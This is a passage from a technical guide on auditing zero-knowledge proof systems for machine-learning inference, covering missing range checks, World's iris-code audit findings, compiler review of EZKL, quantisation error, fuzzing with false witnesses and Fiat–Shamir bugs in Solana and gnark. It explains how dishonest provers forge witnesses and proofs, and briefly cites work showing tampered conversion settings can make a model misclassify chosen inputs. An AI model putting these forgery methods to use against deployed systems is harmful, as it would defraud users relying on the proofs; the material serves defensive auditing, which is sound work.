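A table can also be too short. If it stops at 511, an honest prover whose input is 512 can't produce a proof, which is a completeness failure.

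### Checks that depend on other checks

A missing range check isn't always a flaw, because another constraint may already limit the value. For example, the false quotient 685 would fail if the next step looked it up in an activation table that only went up to 511, but it would pass if the next step were another multiplication with no limit on its inputs.

Where an auditor finds the range check on an activation's input depends on the toolkit. Xue and colleagues compare EZKL with zkml, an academic framework. In zkml, each activation lookup has its own check on the input range, while EZKL relies on the earlier step that split the number into digits. An auditor reading an EZKL activation on its own would therefore see no range check and would have to trace the input back to find one.

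Developers have a reason to remove checks that seem unnecessary, because each one adds computation to proving. Xue and colleagues built a tool that removes redundant checks from these two frameworks' circuits without changing which witnesses they accept. On average it removed 25.5% of the constraints and cut proving time by 33.4%.

Removing redundant checks by hand is risky because two checks may each be redundant only while the other is present. Suppose a circuit requires x + y = 10 and checks that x and y are both between 0 and 10. A developer can safely remove either range check, because the equation and the remaining check imply it. If the developer removes both, the prover can use x = −5 and y = 15. Xue and colleagues report that dependencies like this recur in the division steps of machine-learning circuits and in range checks that span several layers. An auditor who reviews each removal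 separately could therefore approve a broken circuit.

### World's secret shares

The second World audit contains two critical findings about this kind of arithmetic, both in the circuit that checks how the phone split the iris code. The splitting method uses a straight line whose height at zero is the secret and whose slope is random. Each server's share is the line's height at a different point, so any two shares are enough to recover the secret.

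The calculation works on blocks of four numbers and should use arithmetic modulo 65,536 (2¹⁶), so that every result lies between 0 and 65,535. The circuit instead worked modulo a very large prime, p. At the end it wrote each total as 65,536 × quotient + share, the same kind of equation as in rescaling.

Finding A concerned negative numbers. The iris code, once combined with a mask, has values of −1, 0 and 1. Modulo 65,536, −1 is 65,535, but the circuit represented it as p − 1, where p is World's prime. Because p is one more than a multiple of 65,536, dividing p − 1 by 65,536 leaves a remainder of 0, so a value of −1 could end up as 0. (Least Authority mistakenly wrote that p itself leaves a remainder of 0, when it leaves 1.)

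In the first position of each block, the three servers should receive s + a, s + d and s + a + d, where s is the encoded secret and a and d are two of the four numbers that make up the slope. The auditors illustrate the damage with s = −1, a = 1 and d = 0, for which the correct values are 0, −1 and 0.

| Server | Total | Correct share | Circuit's total | Circuit's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | −1 + 1 | 0 | p, which wraps to 0 | 0 |
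| Second | −1 + 0 | 65,535 | p − 1 | 0 |
| Third | −1 + 1 + 0 | 0 | p, which wraps to 0 | 0 |

Subtracting the second share from the third should recover a. The correct shares give 0 − 65,535, which is 1 modulo 65,536. The circuit's shares give 0.

Almost every iris code contains a −1, so even without an attack, honest users would have sent the servers bad shares along with valid proofs. The developers fixed the problem by adding 65,536 when calculating the masked code, which turns −1 into 65,535 and leaves 0 and 1 unchanged modulo 65,536.

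Finding B did require a dishonest user. The four numbers in the slope should each lie between 0 and 65,535, but the circuit accepted any number in the field. In the auditors' example, the user chooses a slope that brings a total to p. The correct share is the remainder when p is divided by 65,536, which is 1, but the circuit first wraps p to 0 and so produces a share of 0.

If the user sets the slope a to p − 1, it acts as −1 in totals that wrap round and as 0 in the others. The three shares then no longer describe a single line, so servers that combine them don't recover the user's iris code. One person could produce new shares for every sign-up by choosing a different oversized slope each time, and would probably get past the check for duplicates. The developers added a lookup that restricts the slope to its proper range, and Least Authority marked both findings as resolved.

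Both findings arise because the circuit works in a different number system from its specification, but they need different checks. An auditor could find A by calculating a few shares independently and comparing the results. To find B, the auditor has to determine which slopes the circuit will accept, including ones that the official software would never generate.

### Root causes

Chaliasos and colleagues grouped the circuit flaws reported between 2018 and early 2024 under nine root causes. They drew mainly on blockchain systems, but each cause has a counterpart in machine learning. Apart from the two World findings, the examples in the table are hypothetical.

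| Root cause | Machine-learning example |
|---|---|
| Code assigns a value but no constraint enforces it | The witness generator picks the class with the highest score, but the circuit never compares the scores |
| Missing constraint on an input | World's slope could be any number in the field (finding B) |
| Unsafe reuse of a circuit | A comparison returns 1 if the model's confidence is above a threshold, but the circuit that calls it never requires a 1 |
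| Wrong translation of logic into constraints | ReLU uses a switch that has no connection to the sign of its input |
| Incorrect custom gate | A running total reads the wrong row and drops one term |
| Unconstrained calculation outside the circuit | Ordinary code normalises a layer's values and puts them back with no check |
| Field arithmetic error | World's −1 turned into 0 (finding A) |
| Bad circuit or protocol design | The commitment to the weights is private, so the prover can use any model |
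| Other programming error | An indexing mistake gives one neuron another neuron's bias |

The categories overlap. Finding B, for instance, is also a field arithmetic error, because the harm comes from wraparound.

Some of these mistakes come from a single wrong operator. In Circom, `<--` assigns a value, while `<==` assigns it and adds a constraint. Chaliasos and colleagues describe a hash circuit that used `<--` where it needed `<==`, so the prover could replace the hash with any number. Tornado Cash, a service for private cryptocurrency payments, relied on that circuit, and the flaw could have let an attacker drain its funds.

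### Reading a circuit by hand

Manual review is mostly slow reading. In *What Is a ZK Audit?*, the security firm Zellic says there is no alternative to repeatedly rereading every constraint in scope. It compares the task to thinking about programming backwards, since the auditor starts from a set of equations and asks what else could satisfy them.

One practical approach is to list every value the prover supplies and find the constraint that forces it. For a single neuron with a rescaling step and a table-based activation, the list might look like this:

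| Private value | What should force it | What the prover gains if it's missing |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | A check that ties this same value to the public commitment | Freedom to run another model |
| Product | The multiplication constraint | Any product |
| Remainder | A range check from 0 to 15 | Any quotient, such as 7 |
| Quotient | The rescaling equation and a range check | A wrapped quotient, such as 685 |
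| Output | A lookup of the quotient and output as a pair | Any output in the table |

The row for the weight is easy to overlook. A circuit may check the weight's commitment correctly and multiply correctly but use a different value for the weight in each step. In a PLONK-style circuit, the auditor would look for the copy constraint that forces the two values to be equal.

Public values must be constrained too. Nethermind's *ZK Circuit Security* (2025), a guide from another audit firm, gives the example of a public input that appears in no constraint. Anyone can take a valid proof, change that input and resubmit the proof. In a zkML system, the unconstrained input might be a customer's request number, which would let the provider reuse one proof for several customers.

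After tracing the values, the auditor compares the constraints with the specification rule by rule. For a neural network, the rules include how to treat negative numbers and whether to rescale before or after adding the bias. An audit checklist from the Nomos project puts this comparison first.

For reusable circuits, Zellic recommends listing what each function assumes about its inputs and checking every place that calls it. In an audit of Scroll, a blockchain system that doesn't run models, the firm found several missing range checks. Chaliasos and colleagues describe a missing range check involving a Scroll circuit that compares two numbers. The circuit needed differences to fit in a byte but relied on the circuits that called it to check this. Developers elsewhere in the codebase thought the comparison circuit did the check, so they left it out.

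Zellic also tells auditors to look for values that are taken out of the circuit and later put back in. A developer may extract a number, perform an awkward calculation on it in ordinary code and insert the result as a new private value. Unless a constraint links the result to the original number, the prover can insert a different value.

### Trying a false witness

When a constraint seems to be missing, the auditor can test this by acting as a dishonest prover. In the rescaling example, the auditor would bypass the witness generator, set q = 7 and r = 848, and recalculate everything that depends on q. Halo2 has a "mock prover", which checks a witness against the constraints without generating a real proof. If it accepts the false values, the auditor can demonstrate the flaw to the developers. In *Zero Knowledge Audit*, Sigma Prime lists such reproductions as part of its reports when a circuit's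 soundness is in question.

The auditor has to choose the false values carefully. If the auditor changes q to 7 but leaves r at 0, the circuit rejects the witness because the rescaling equation fails, so this rejection is no evidence that the range check on r works. Random values are little better, because in a large field they almost never satisfy even one equation. The auditor usually has to solve the equations for a second solution, or try values where wraparound is likely, such as 0, 1 and numbers just below the prime. When the circuit rejects a well-chosen witness, it's worth checking which constraint failed, in case it was an unrelated one.

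An ordinary test would not reveal the problem. It runs the official witness generator, which calculates q = 60 and r = 0, and then confirms that the verifier accepts the proof. The test would still pass if a developer deleted the range check on r, or even every constraint in the circuit, because it only checks that the verifier accepts honest proofs.

Tests with false witnesses have found flaws even in widely used software. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports on a tool that injects false witnesses into general-purpose software for building circuits. The tool found seven bugs that affected soundness. It detected six of them when the software accepted a false witness.

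Least Authority judged World's test coverage sufficient and noted that every test passed, but the tests missed finding A, which affected nearly every user. The auditors asked for a new test that checks the circuit's output. Comparing the shares with a separate calculation would have exposed finding A, but would have exposed finding B only if someone had also supplied a slope larger than 65,535.

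## Checking the compiler that turns a model into a circuit

Most zkML users never write a constraint. According to EZKL's documentation, developers need no knowledge of cryptography or circuit design, because the compiler produces the circuit from the model file. Each new model, and often each new setting, therefore produces a circuit that no auditor has read.

Two compilers can also produce very different circuits from the same model. When Xue and colleagues compiled a small digit-recognition network, the zkml framework produced about 6,300 constraints and EZKL about 416,500. For MobileNet-v2, an image classifier designed for phones, EZKL produced 25.3 million.

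### What a review of the compiler covers

A compiler builds circuits from templates, one for each kind of operation, and fills in details such as the number of inputs and the scale. An auditor can check once whether the division template is correct for every setting the compiler allows. If it is, the result applies to every division in every model compiled with that version of the compiler.

The danger is a template that is correct only for some settings. The rescaling example in the previous section was safe with a divisor of 16, a prime of 10,007 and a quotient of at most 624. Suppose a user changes the scale so the divisor becomes 32, but the compiler keeps the limit of 624. The product 960 should now be rescaled to 30. A prover can instead choose a quotient of 342 and a remainder of 23, because 32 × 342 + 23 = 10,967, which equals 960 modulo 10,007. Both numbers pass their range checks.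 An auditor who had examined only circuits with a divisor of 16 would have missed this error. The compiler has to calculate the limit from the setting, or refuse settings for which the limit is too high.

The templates also have to work together. An EZKL activation relies on an earlier step to limit its input, so auditors need to confirm that every path through the compiler includes that step, even paths that only unusual models take. The result holds only for the version the auditors read, because any later version may change a template or add an operator.

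### The Trail of Bits review of EZKL

The best-known audit of a zkML compiler is Trail of Bits' review of EZKL, which Zkonduit develops. Trail of Bits' catalogue entry, which gives the 11 weeks of effort mentioned earlier, dates the review to March 2025 and lists it under cryptography reviews. The front page of the *EZKL* code repository links to the full report and gives the audited version as 21.0.0. Neither page specifies which folders the auditors read, or whether they covered the compiler, the proof system or both. The pages also don't list the problems found, their severity or which ones Zkonduit fixed.

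The missing list of findings doesn't mean there were none, and other entries in the same catalogue are fuller. Trail of Bits' *Axiom Halo2 Libraries* (2023) covers a 14-week review of tools that are used to write Halo2 circuits but don't run models. It lists 29 issues, three of them high severity and six medium. One of the medium issues is titled "Risk of unconstrained inner product in release builds". An inner product is the multiply-and-add calculation that each neuron performs, and a release build is the version of a program that users run, rather than the one developers use for debugging. The title suggests that tests on a debugging build might not have revealed the problem. The issue concerns Axiom's code and isn't evidence about EZKL's.

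Lagrange's DeepProve, the GKR-based library described earlier, became open source in June 2026. It has no known published audit. Customers have no basis for treating it as audited until Lagrange cites a report that specifies the version and scope of the audit.

### Where compilation can go wrong

The compiler first has to interpret the model file the same way as the software that trained and tested the model. For example, dividing −7 by 2 gives −3 if the software drops the fraction and −4 if it rounds down. A circuit that follows the wrong convention may be sound and still compute a different model. EZKL's developers fixed a problem of this kind by making integer division follow the ONNX convention. The fix appears in the release notes for changes from version 18.1.5 to 19.0.7, as reproduced by Safety CLI, a security tool for software packages. These versions came before the audited one,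 and the notes don't list who reported the problems.

Model files can also be malicious. In January and February 2026, Trail of Bits audited ExecuTorch, which runs PyTorch models on phones and other devices but doesn't generate proofs. OSTIF, a non-profit that arranges audits of open-source software, reports that the engineers focused on how ExecuTorch reads model files and whether it handles memory safely. A company that compiles other people's models for zkML faces the same risk, since an attacker could use a crafted file to attack the computer running the compiler before any proof exists.

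The auditor next checks the scales. The simplest compilers use one scale throughout, but values in different parts of a network vary widely in size. *NanoZK* (2026) describes a proof system for language models that uses three formats. Values passed between layers lie between −1 and 1 and have a scale of 2¹⁵. Attention scores, which determine how strongly one word influences another, lie between −8 and 8 and have a scale of 2¹¹. Sums of squares can reach 64 and have a scale of 2⁹. The circuit must convert every number that passes from one format to another.

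The scale also determines the size of the lookup tables. To cover inputs from −8 to 8 at a scale of 16, an activation table needs 257 entries. At a scale of 4,096 it needs 65,537. A user who wants proofs that take less computation will choose a smaller table, which may not cover inputs larger than any in the sample data used to choose the settings.

Padding is a less obvious risk. Suppose a compiler fills the unused rows of a sigmoid table with the pair (0, 0). The sigmoid of 0 is 0.5, or 8 at a scale of 16, so the table should contain (0, 8). With the padding, it contains both pairs, and the prover can use either 0 or 8 as the output. An auditor would find this by examining the finished table, including the rows that an honest prover never uses.

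Rescaling requires the compiler to add the range checks already described and to track each number's current scale. In the earlier example, a weight of 0.75 and an input of 1.5 gave a product of 288 at a scale of 256. Suppose the neuron also has a bias (a constant added to its total) of 0.5. At a scale of 256, the bias is 128, and the total of 416 correctly represents 1.625. If the compiler adds the bias at its original scale of 16, it adds only 8, and the total of 296 represents about 1.16. Every honest proof would then pass verification with the wrong answer.

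Each operator can have its own difficulties. Classifiers often end with argmax, which returns the position of the highest score. If the scores are 8, 3 and 8, a circuit that checks only that no score exceeds the chosen one will accept either the first or third position, so the prover can choose between those two classes. Such ties are rare in the original model, but quantisation creates them. For example, scores of 0.51 and 0.53 both become 8 at a scale of 16. The EZKL release notes list a fix that forces a single answer when scores tie, but don't describe what a dishonest prover could have done before it.

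The last decision is which values are public. EZKL supports proofs about a public model with private data and about a private model with public data. In the circuits that Xue and colleagues studied, the weights are part of the private witness. Unless the circuit ties these weights to a public commitment, a prover can substitute any weights that fit the same architecture. An auditor can check that EZKL creates this commitment on request, but each customer has to check that the provider requested it.

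Circuits already in use keep the flaw even after the developers fix the compiler. The EZKL release that contained these fixes also made existing proving and verifying keys incompatible, so providers who upgraded had to generate new keys and distribute the new verifying key. A customer who kept the old verifying key would still accept proofs made with the old circuit.

### How far the proved model departs from the original

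Even a compiler with none of these mistakes can produce a circuit whose answers differ from the original model's, because the proof covers only the quantised model. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) defines "fidelity" as how well the quantised model preserves the original's quality, and describes a proof as meaningless in practice if too much of that quality is lost.

Each rounding step adds a small error, and later layers can enlarge it. *Bionetta* (2025) derives a limit on the error from a single addition. If the scale is 2^ρ, converting each number introduces an error of less than 2^−ρ, so the sum is off by at most 2 × 2^−ρ, or 0.125 at a scale of 16. In a multiplication, each number's rounding error is multiplied by the other number, so large values magnify it.

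Suppose a network has four layers, each of which multiplies its input by 1.4. At a scale of 16, the weight 1.4 becomes 22.4, which rounds to 22, representing 1.375. An input of 0.7 becomes 11.2, which rounds to 11. The first layer computes 11 × 22 = 242, then divides by 16 to get 15.125, which rounds to 15.

| Stage | Original value | Integer in the circuit | Value it represents | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
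| Input | 0.7000 | 11 | 0.6875 | 0.0125 |
| Layer 1 | 0.9800 | 15 | 0.9375 | 0.0425 |
| Layer 2 | 1.3720 | 21 | 1.3125 | 0.0595 |
| Layer 3 | 1.9208 | 29 | 1.8125 | 0.1083 |
| Layer 4 | 2.6891 | 40 | 2.5000 | 0.1891 |

The error grows from under 2% of the input to 7% of the output. If a lender approves anyone who scores above 2.6, it would approve this applicant using the original model but refuse them using the circuit, and the proof of the circuit's result would be valid. At a scale of 4,096, the final error falls to about 0.0006. Real networks have many weights that round in different directions, so some of the errors cancel, but nobody can assume this without measuring it.

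*Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference* (2026) measured how rounding error builds up in a small transformer when each block passes its rounded output to the next. With a scale of 2²⁰, the largest relative error was 0.0136%, in the last block. For the first block, raising the scale from 2¹⁶ to 2²⁰ cut the error by a factor of about 16. A scale of 2²⁴ reduced the error further, but the largest running totals grew from 46 bits to 54, so the circuit's range checks have to allow for numbers of that size.

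Other researchers measure how conversion affects accuracy. In *TeleSparse* (2025), the image classifier ResNet-20 fell from 68.7% to 67.9%, and Tiny-ViT from 72.2% to 71.4%. Losses this small may be acceptable, but they don't show how many individual answers changed. Out of 1,000 images, a fall of 0.8 points could mean that 8 correct answers became wrong, or 50 became wrong while 42 wrong ones became right. A customer disputing one decision needs to know whether the original and converted models agree on that input.

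Average accuracy can also hide deliberate changes. *The Phantom Menace in Crypto-Based PET-Hardened Deep Learning Models* (Peng, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) showed that someone who controls the conversion settings can make the converted model misclassify chosen inputs while keeping its overall accuracy close to the original's. An audit therefore needs to check the settings as carefully as the weights.

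Rounding matters most when the proof is meant to guarantee something. *Certified but Private* describes PANDA, a system that proves limits on how much a network's output can change when its input changes slightly. PANDA's limits differed from those of the ordinary calculation by single-digit percentages. An error of that size is small for a prediction, but a limit that is even slightly too tight is false. The paper says it hasn't shown that the rounded calculation gives valid limits for the quantised network, and that proving a maximum for the error from rounding is inherently difficult.

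### Checking each generated circuit

One remedy, which software engineers call translation validation, is to check every circuit after compilation instead of relying on the compiler. The easiest version is for the customer to repeat the compilation. If the architecture and settings are public and the weights are private witness values, the customer can run the same version of the compiler with the same public parameters and compare the resulting verifying key with the provider's. A match shows that the provider didn't substitute another circuit. The comparison doesn't reveal compiler bugs, because both circuits would contain them.

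Finding such a bug requires calculating the model's answers independently. *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference* did this in two stages. The first compared a high-precision version of each block's equations with the original PyTorch block and found differences of at most 4.63 × 10⁻⁸. In the second, a separate Rust program repeated the whole-number calculation and compared hashes of the results, and all 38 hashes matched in each of 24 tests. Together, these results are good evidence that the whole-number calculation follows the intended equations on those inputs, but they don't show that the constraints would reject a false witness.

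Software can also analyse the constraints themselves. Xue and colleagues' tool for removing redundant checks records every constraint while Halo2's mock prover assembles the circuit, then works out what range each value can take. It processed a circuit of 38.4 million constraints in 2.9 hours. For each set of checks it removes, it produces a certificate that Rocq, a program for checking mathematical proofs, can verify. The certificate shows that the smaller circuit accepts exactly the same witnesses as the one EZKL generated, including any false ones.

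Proving that a generated circuit matches its model is much harder. Even the narrower problem of finding redundant checks took an exact solver 11.4 hours on a circuit with 116 constraints. The solver failed to finish within 24 hours on four larger circuits, the largest with about 7,200 constraints. Xue and colleagues' tool found the same redundant checks in the 116-constraint circuit in 0.06 seconds, but its speed comes from approximations that can miss some redundant checks.

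### Testing the compiler with random models

The other remedy is fuzzing, which means running a program on many automatically generated inputs. For a zkML compiler, the inputs would be small random networks with unusual shapes, scales and combinations of operators. The best evidence that this could work comes from tests of zk-regex, which is a library of circuits for finding patterns in text, not a model compiler. In *Towards Fuzzing Zero-Knowledge Proof Circuits*, Chaliasos, Al-Fath and Donaldson (2025) found 13 new bugs in zk-regex that its developers confirmed.

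The false-witness tool from *Lie to Me* generates random programs for four circuit compilers and runs each program on two inputs that give different outputs. It then combines the first input with the second output and fills in the intermediate values from both runs. This witness must be false, because the program gives only one output for each input. If the two runs differ too much, constraints unrelated to the bug will reject the witness, so the tool changes only a single use of one input.

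One of the programs used a library function in the language Noir that returns a point on a curve and a flag for a special point called infinity. The program should return 42 for an input of 1, with the flag off, and 123 for an input of 0, with the flag on. The tool kept the input of 1 and its coordinates but switched the flag on and changed the output to 123. Noir accepted this because no constraint connected the flag to the coordinates. A similar test for zkML could combine an image of a cat with the output for an image of a dog.

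Testing only honest runs under the same time limit exposed none of the flaws that the tool found through false witnesses. The researchers ran the tool ten times for each repaired bug, for up to a week each time. It found one serious Noir flaw in every run, typically in under an hour and a half. It took about three days to find the flag problem and missed it in one run, and it missed a sign error in software for Circom in all ten. A week of fuzzing without a failure is therefore weak evidence that a compiler is sound.

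Testing with false witnesses also can't expose a mistake that affects the witness generator and the constraints equally. A bug in Noir deleted some type conversions before the compiler generated either one, so the supposedly honest runs already contained the error. The researchers noticed it only because it sometimes caused a crash. Similarly, if a zkML compiler misread a model file, the witness and constraints could agree on the wrong model.

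To catch that, the tester has to compare the circuit's output with a separate calculation. If the tester uses the original model, the test needs a tolerance, because rounding makes the two outputs differ slightly. With a tolerance of 5%, a bug that shifts every output by 3% would pass. A separate program that repeats the quantised calculation in whole numbers needs no tolerance, but its author has to work from the specification, because a program based on the compiler's code could repeat the compiler's bugs.

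## Checking the proof system and the verifier

A circuit that contains every constraint it needs can still be insecure, because the verifier may not check all of them. In the first World audit, Least Authority found no missing constraints in the iris-code circuit, but it found that a dishonest user could get a proof accepted while ignoring some of the existing constraints.

### A proof with a part left out

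World's verifier checks a GKR circuit layer by layer, starting from the outputs. Worldcoin explains that Remainder requires every output to be zero, so developers write each rule as a calculation that gives zero when the rule holds. For example, a circuit can check that a digit b of the iris code is 0 or 1 by outputting b × b − b, which is zero only for those two values.

Suppose a layer contains two values, 6 and 20. The verifier treats them as heights on a straight line, with 6 at position 0 and 20 at position 1, and picks a random position, such as 3. The height there is 6 + 3 × 14 = 48. If a prover falsely claimed the values were 6 and 21, the height would be 51. Two different lines cross at most once, so a false claim almost always gives the wrong height. Larger layers use the same method with more variables.

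Sum-check then turns the claim about 48 into a claim about a random position in the previous layer, and the process repeats until it reaches the inputs.

Each output starts a chain like this. The verifier that Least Authority reviewed never checked that the proof contained a chain for every output in the circuit. A user could delete the output for the binary check, its layer proofs and the matching claim about the iris code. The verifier would check the remaining chains and accept the proof.

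A lookup argument needs random numbers as inputs to the circuit, and Worldcoin's *GKR Input Layer* explains that the verifier supplies them after the prover has committed to everything else. The way the verifier checked those inputs prevented a prover from dropping any chain that reached one. The binary check didn't use them, so a prover could drop its chain. Least Authority rated this flaw, finding A, critical and highly feasible.

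The audit report doesn't explain what a user would gain from an iris code with digits other than 0 and 1, but leaving out the same check would be serious in a neural network. The ReLU circuit described earlier has a switch b that should be 0 or 1. The circuit outputs b × x and range-checks (2b − 1) × x. If the proof doesn't check that b is 0 or 1, the prover can set b = 2 when x = 5. The range-checked value is then 15, which is well within the limit, and the neuron outputs 10 instead of 5.

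The developers fixed the flaw by making the verifier count the parts of each proof.

| Number in the verifier's own circuit description | Number it must match in the proof |
|---|---|
| Random challenge inputs | Claims about those inputs |
| Input layers | Claims about public values plus proofs about committed inputs |
| Intermediate layers | Layer proofs |
| Output layers | Output-layer proofs |

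These counts catch a missing part, but they don't show that each proof belongs to a different layer. An auditor reviewing a repair like this should also confirm that the verifier matches every proof to its own layer. Otherwise a prover could send an easy proof twice and leave out a hard one.

Least Authority also attacked the verifier by modifying the prover to send various combinations of zeros and ones, and found no flaw that way. A test has to delete part of a proof as well as change its values to expose finding A.

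### A short commitment and a repeated proof

Finding B was an incomplete check on the commitments to the private inputs. Hyrax arranges these inputs in a table and commits to each row separately. To check a claim about the inputs, the verifier multiplies each row's commitment by a number it computes itself, then adds the results. A table with four rows needs four commitments, but the code checked the number only when there should have been exactly one. A user could send three and skip the parts of the circuit that depended on the fourth row.

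The Orb's commitment to the image protected World from this flaw, which would be critical in a system without such a commitment. For example, when a hospital proves a model's result on secret patient records, the customer may have no independent commitment to those records.

Finding C could be exploited using only proofs of true statements. A complete World submission consists of six proofs, which cover both eyes and both versions of the iris code. The left and right eyes used the same circuits, and nothing in a proof identified the eye, so anyone with a valid proof for one eye could submit it for both. The fix, described earlier, relies on signed hashes of the commitments.

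A model vendor could use the same trick on a benchmark. If the vendor has to prove 1,000 correct answers, it could prove one and submit that proof 1,000 times, unless the verifier checks that each proof refers to a different question.

### What the phone could leak

The last two findings, D and E, threatened the secrecy of the iris image. To commit to the image, the phone multiplies points on an elliptic curve by secret numbers. The code used a method called double-and-add, which goes through a number's binary digits and performs an extra addition for every 1. The multiplication therefore takes longer when the number has more ones.

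A single timing reveals little, and most users run the upgrade only once. An attacker who could trigger the calculation repeatedly on the phone might recover the whole image, unless the app used a commitment prepared in advance. Least Authority rated the impact critical but the likelihood very low, because someone with that much access would probably have easier attacks. The developers rewrote the multiplication so that it always takes the same time.

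Finding E was that secret data could remain in memory after the program ended. The developers responded by erasing blinding factors (the random numbers that hide committed values) and other sensitive random values. The auditors marked the finding as resolved, although the status entry doesn't mention the iris data also named in the finding. In the second audit, they found the same kind of leak in the new code, and this time the developers erased all sensitive values.

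### Settings supplied by the prover

Besides the two circuit flaws already described, Least Authority found four critical flaws in the verifier during the second audit. Two of the verifier flaws let the prover choose settings that the proof's security depended on.

In finding C of that audit, the verifier read its configuration from the proof, including the choice of hash function. One of the options was a Rust hash that isn't cryptographically secure. The program compared the verifier's configuration with the prover's, but they always matched because it had just built one from the other. The audit report doesn't include the hash's purpose, but the choice may be the setting in Worldcoin's *Module circuit_hash* that selects the hash used to add the circuit description to the transcript, the running record from which the challenges are computed. The developers fixed the configuration to the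 same constant for the prover and the verifier.

Finding D concerned Pedersen commitments, which Hyrax uses to hide the prover's messages. Each commitment combines a value and a random blinding factor with two public points on an elliptic curve, called generators. A commitment is binding if the prover can't change the value later. Pedersen commitments are binding only if nobody knows how one generator relates to the other.

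A prover who knows how a commitment's two generators are related can later claim to have committed to a different value. To illustrate with ordinary numbers, suppose the commitment is value + 5 × blinding factor. A prover who knows the 5 can commit to 3 with a blinding factor of 4, which gives 23, and later claim to have committed to 13 with a blinding factor of 2, which also gives 23. With properly chosen curve points, finding the equivalent of the 5 is infeasible. The verifier in the second audit took the generators from the proof, so a dishonest user could have picked a pair with a known relationship.

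The first audit raised no concern about the generators because the verifier in that code derived them from a fixed public string. The same proof system could therefore be sound in one program and insecure in another that called it differently. According to the second report, World's developers had found and fixed the generator problem before the audit.

Least Authority traced these flaws, and three others in the verifier, to how the developers had mixed the prover and verifier in one program. It also couldn't tell whether the verifier built its own circuit or loaded one that the prover had made, which mattered because a false circuit would make every other check pointless. By the time of the fix review, the verifiers were reading a circuit from a file that a separate program had generated locally.

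To find such flaws, an auditor can list everything the verifier reads and trace where each item came from. The prover must supply the proof, and perhaps some of the public values, but the circuit, generators and security settings should not come from the prover. In Worldcoin's current Remainder tutorial, the proving function returns a configuration along with the proof, and the example passes that configuration to the verifier. This is harmless in a demonstration where one program is both prover and verifier, but a developer who copied it into a product would need to restrict which configurations the verifier accepts.

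### Proofs that have to agree

The other two critical verifier flaws, E and F, came from treating related proofs as independent. The shares that World's phone sends to the three servers are points on one line, so the proofs for all three must use the same slope. In finding E, the verifier did not check that the slopes matched.

Suppose the secret is 10 and the servers' positions on the line are 1, 2 and 3. (World's real calculation uses modular arithmetic on blocks of four numbers.) A dishonest user chooses slopes of 3, 8 and 5, so the shares are 13, 26 and 25. Each share is correct for its own slope, and each proof passes. But the first two servers would recover a secret of 0, the first and third 7, and the second and third 28. The user could sign up again with different slopes, and the servers would have no consistent code to compare. The developers made each verifier check the slope commitments.

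In Finding F, described earlier, the verifiers did not check that a user's two proofs referred to the same iris code. World's official prover used the same commitment in both proofs, so honest use never exposed the gap. The repair added two comparisons to each of the three verifiers, one for the iris code and one for its mask.

These comparisons depend on the generators being secure. If a user can open one commitment to two different values, matching commitments don't prove matching data, and the repair for finding F fails. An auditor can't approve a comparison without also checking the commitment scheme.

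The same problem arises when a model is too large to prove at once and the provider splits it into pieces. One proof might cover the first ten layers and another the next ten. If the first proof starts with a photograph of a cat but the second starts with intermediate values from a photograph of a dog, both proofs are still valid, and the final answer is "dog". The verifier therefore has to check that the first proof's outputs match the second proof's inputs.

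| What the verifier compares | What the provider could do without the check |
|---|---|
| Each piece's output with the next piece's input | Switch to another photograph halfway through |
| Every piece's weights with the published commitments | Use a cheaper model for some layers |
| The first input with the customer's request | Answer a different question |
| The number and order of the pieces | Skip or repeat layers |

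The first comparison is harder when commitments hide their contents, because the same value can produce different commitments. In the example with ordinary numbers, committing to 3 gives 23 with a blinding factor of 4 and 33 with a blinding factor of 6. The provider therefore has to reuse the same commitment in both proofs, as World's official prover did, or supply another proof that the two commitments contain the same value.

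### Hashing before the challenge

All these checks assume that the prover can't predict the verifier's random challenges. The Fiat–Shamir transform replaces those challenges with hashes of the prover's earlier messages. This works because a prover who changes an earlier message also changes the hash, so the old answer no longer passes verification.

The hash that produces each challenge must cover the public parameters, the public inputs and every prover message up to that point. In a zkML proof, the public inputs include the model's claimed output. If the hash left out that output, a provider might be able to choose it after seeing the challenge.

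Leaving out even one message can be fatal. Verifiers often save time by combining several checks into one. To confirm that two quantities are both zero, the verifier can pick a random number u and check that

first + u × second = 0

A prover who must choose both quantities before learning u will almost certainly fail if either is wrong. But if the prover already knows that u = 7, it can choose −7 and 1, which pass because −7 + 7 × 1 = 0.

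*The Last Challenge Attack on Fiat-Shamir in KZG-based SNARKs*, by Ciobotaru, Peter and Velichkov, describes an attack of this kind that worked on software for checking PLONK proofs on the Linea blockchain network. The verifier combined two parts of the proof using a challenge that didn't depend on either part. A dishonest prover could calculate the challenge first, then find the two parts by solving two linear equations, and the verifier would always accept the forged proof. An audit found the flaw in September 2023, before the software's release, and the maintainers of gnark, the library involved, published an advisory the next month.

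Ciobotaru and colleagues warn that developers may be less careful with challenges that only the verifier uses, because the prover never has to respond to them. Auditors of PLONK-style zkML verifiers should check those challenges too.

In the first World audit, Least Authority found no security problem with the Fiat–Shamir code. It suggested starting each hash with a domain separator, which is a label for the protocol. It also suggested leaving out one value that the verifier could calculate from data it had already received. The developers made both changes.

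### The Solana flaws

Solana, a blockchain whose proofs don't involve machine-learning models, had two failures of this kind in 2025. Its ZK ElGamal Proof program checks confidential transfers, which hide the number of tokens sent. Some tokens charge a percentage fee on each transfer, rounded up and capped. With a rate of 1% and a cap of 2, the fee is 1 on a transfer of 50 and 2 on a transfer of 300.

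The fee is hidden as well, since it could reveal the amount. The sender proves that the fee is either the correct percentage or the maximum, without revealing which. Usually only one is true, so the sender fakes the other half of the proof by choosing its challenge in advance. The verifier requires the two halves' challenges to add up to a number the sender couldn't predict. If that number is 60 and the sender chose 23 for the fake half, the real half must use 37.

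The 23 comes from the sender, so it has to go into the hash like any other message, even though it is called a challenge. Solana's program left this challenge out of the hash when generating a second random number, which it used to combine several equations into one check. A dishonest sender could see the second number first and then choose a challenge that made the check pass.

zkSecurity's *Uncovering the Phantom Challenge Soundness Bug in Solana's ZK ElGamal Proof Program* includes a working forgery. An attacker could have set any fee, which would make it possible to avoid fees, destroy a recipient's tokens or create new ones. The underlying fix was a single line of code that added the missing challenge to the hash.

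It was the program's second such flaw in two months. Solana Foundation's *Post Mortem* describes the first, which a researcher reported on 16 April. In that case too, the program had left components of the proof out of a hash. On 17 April, engineers found a similar problem in another part of the code, which needed its own patch. Three security firms reviewed the patches to the program, which had already been audited.

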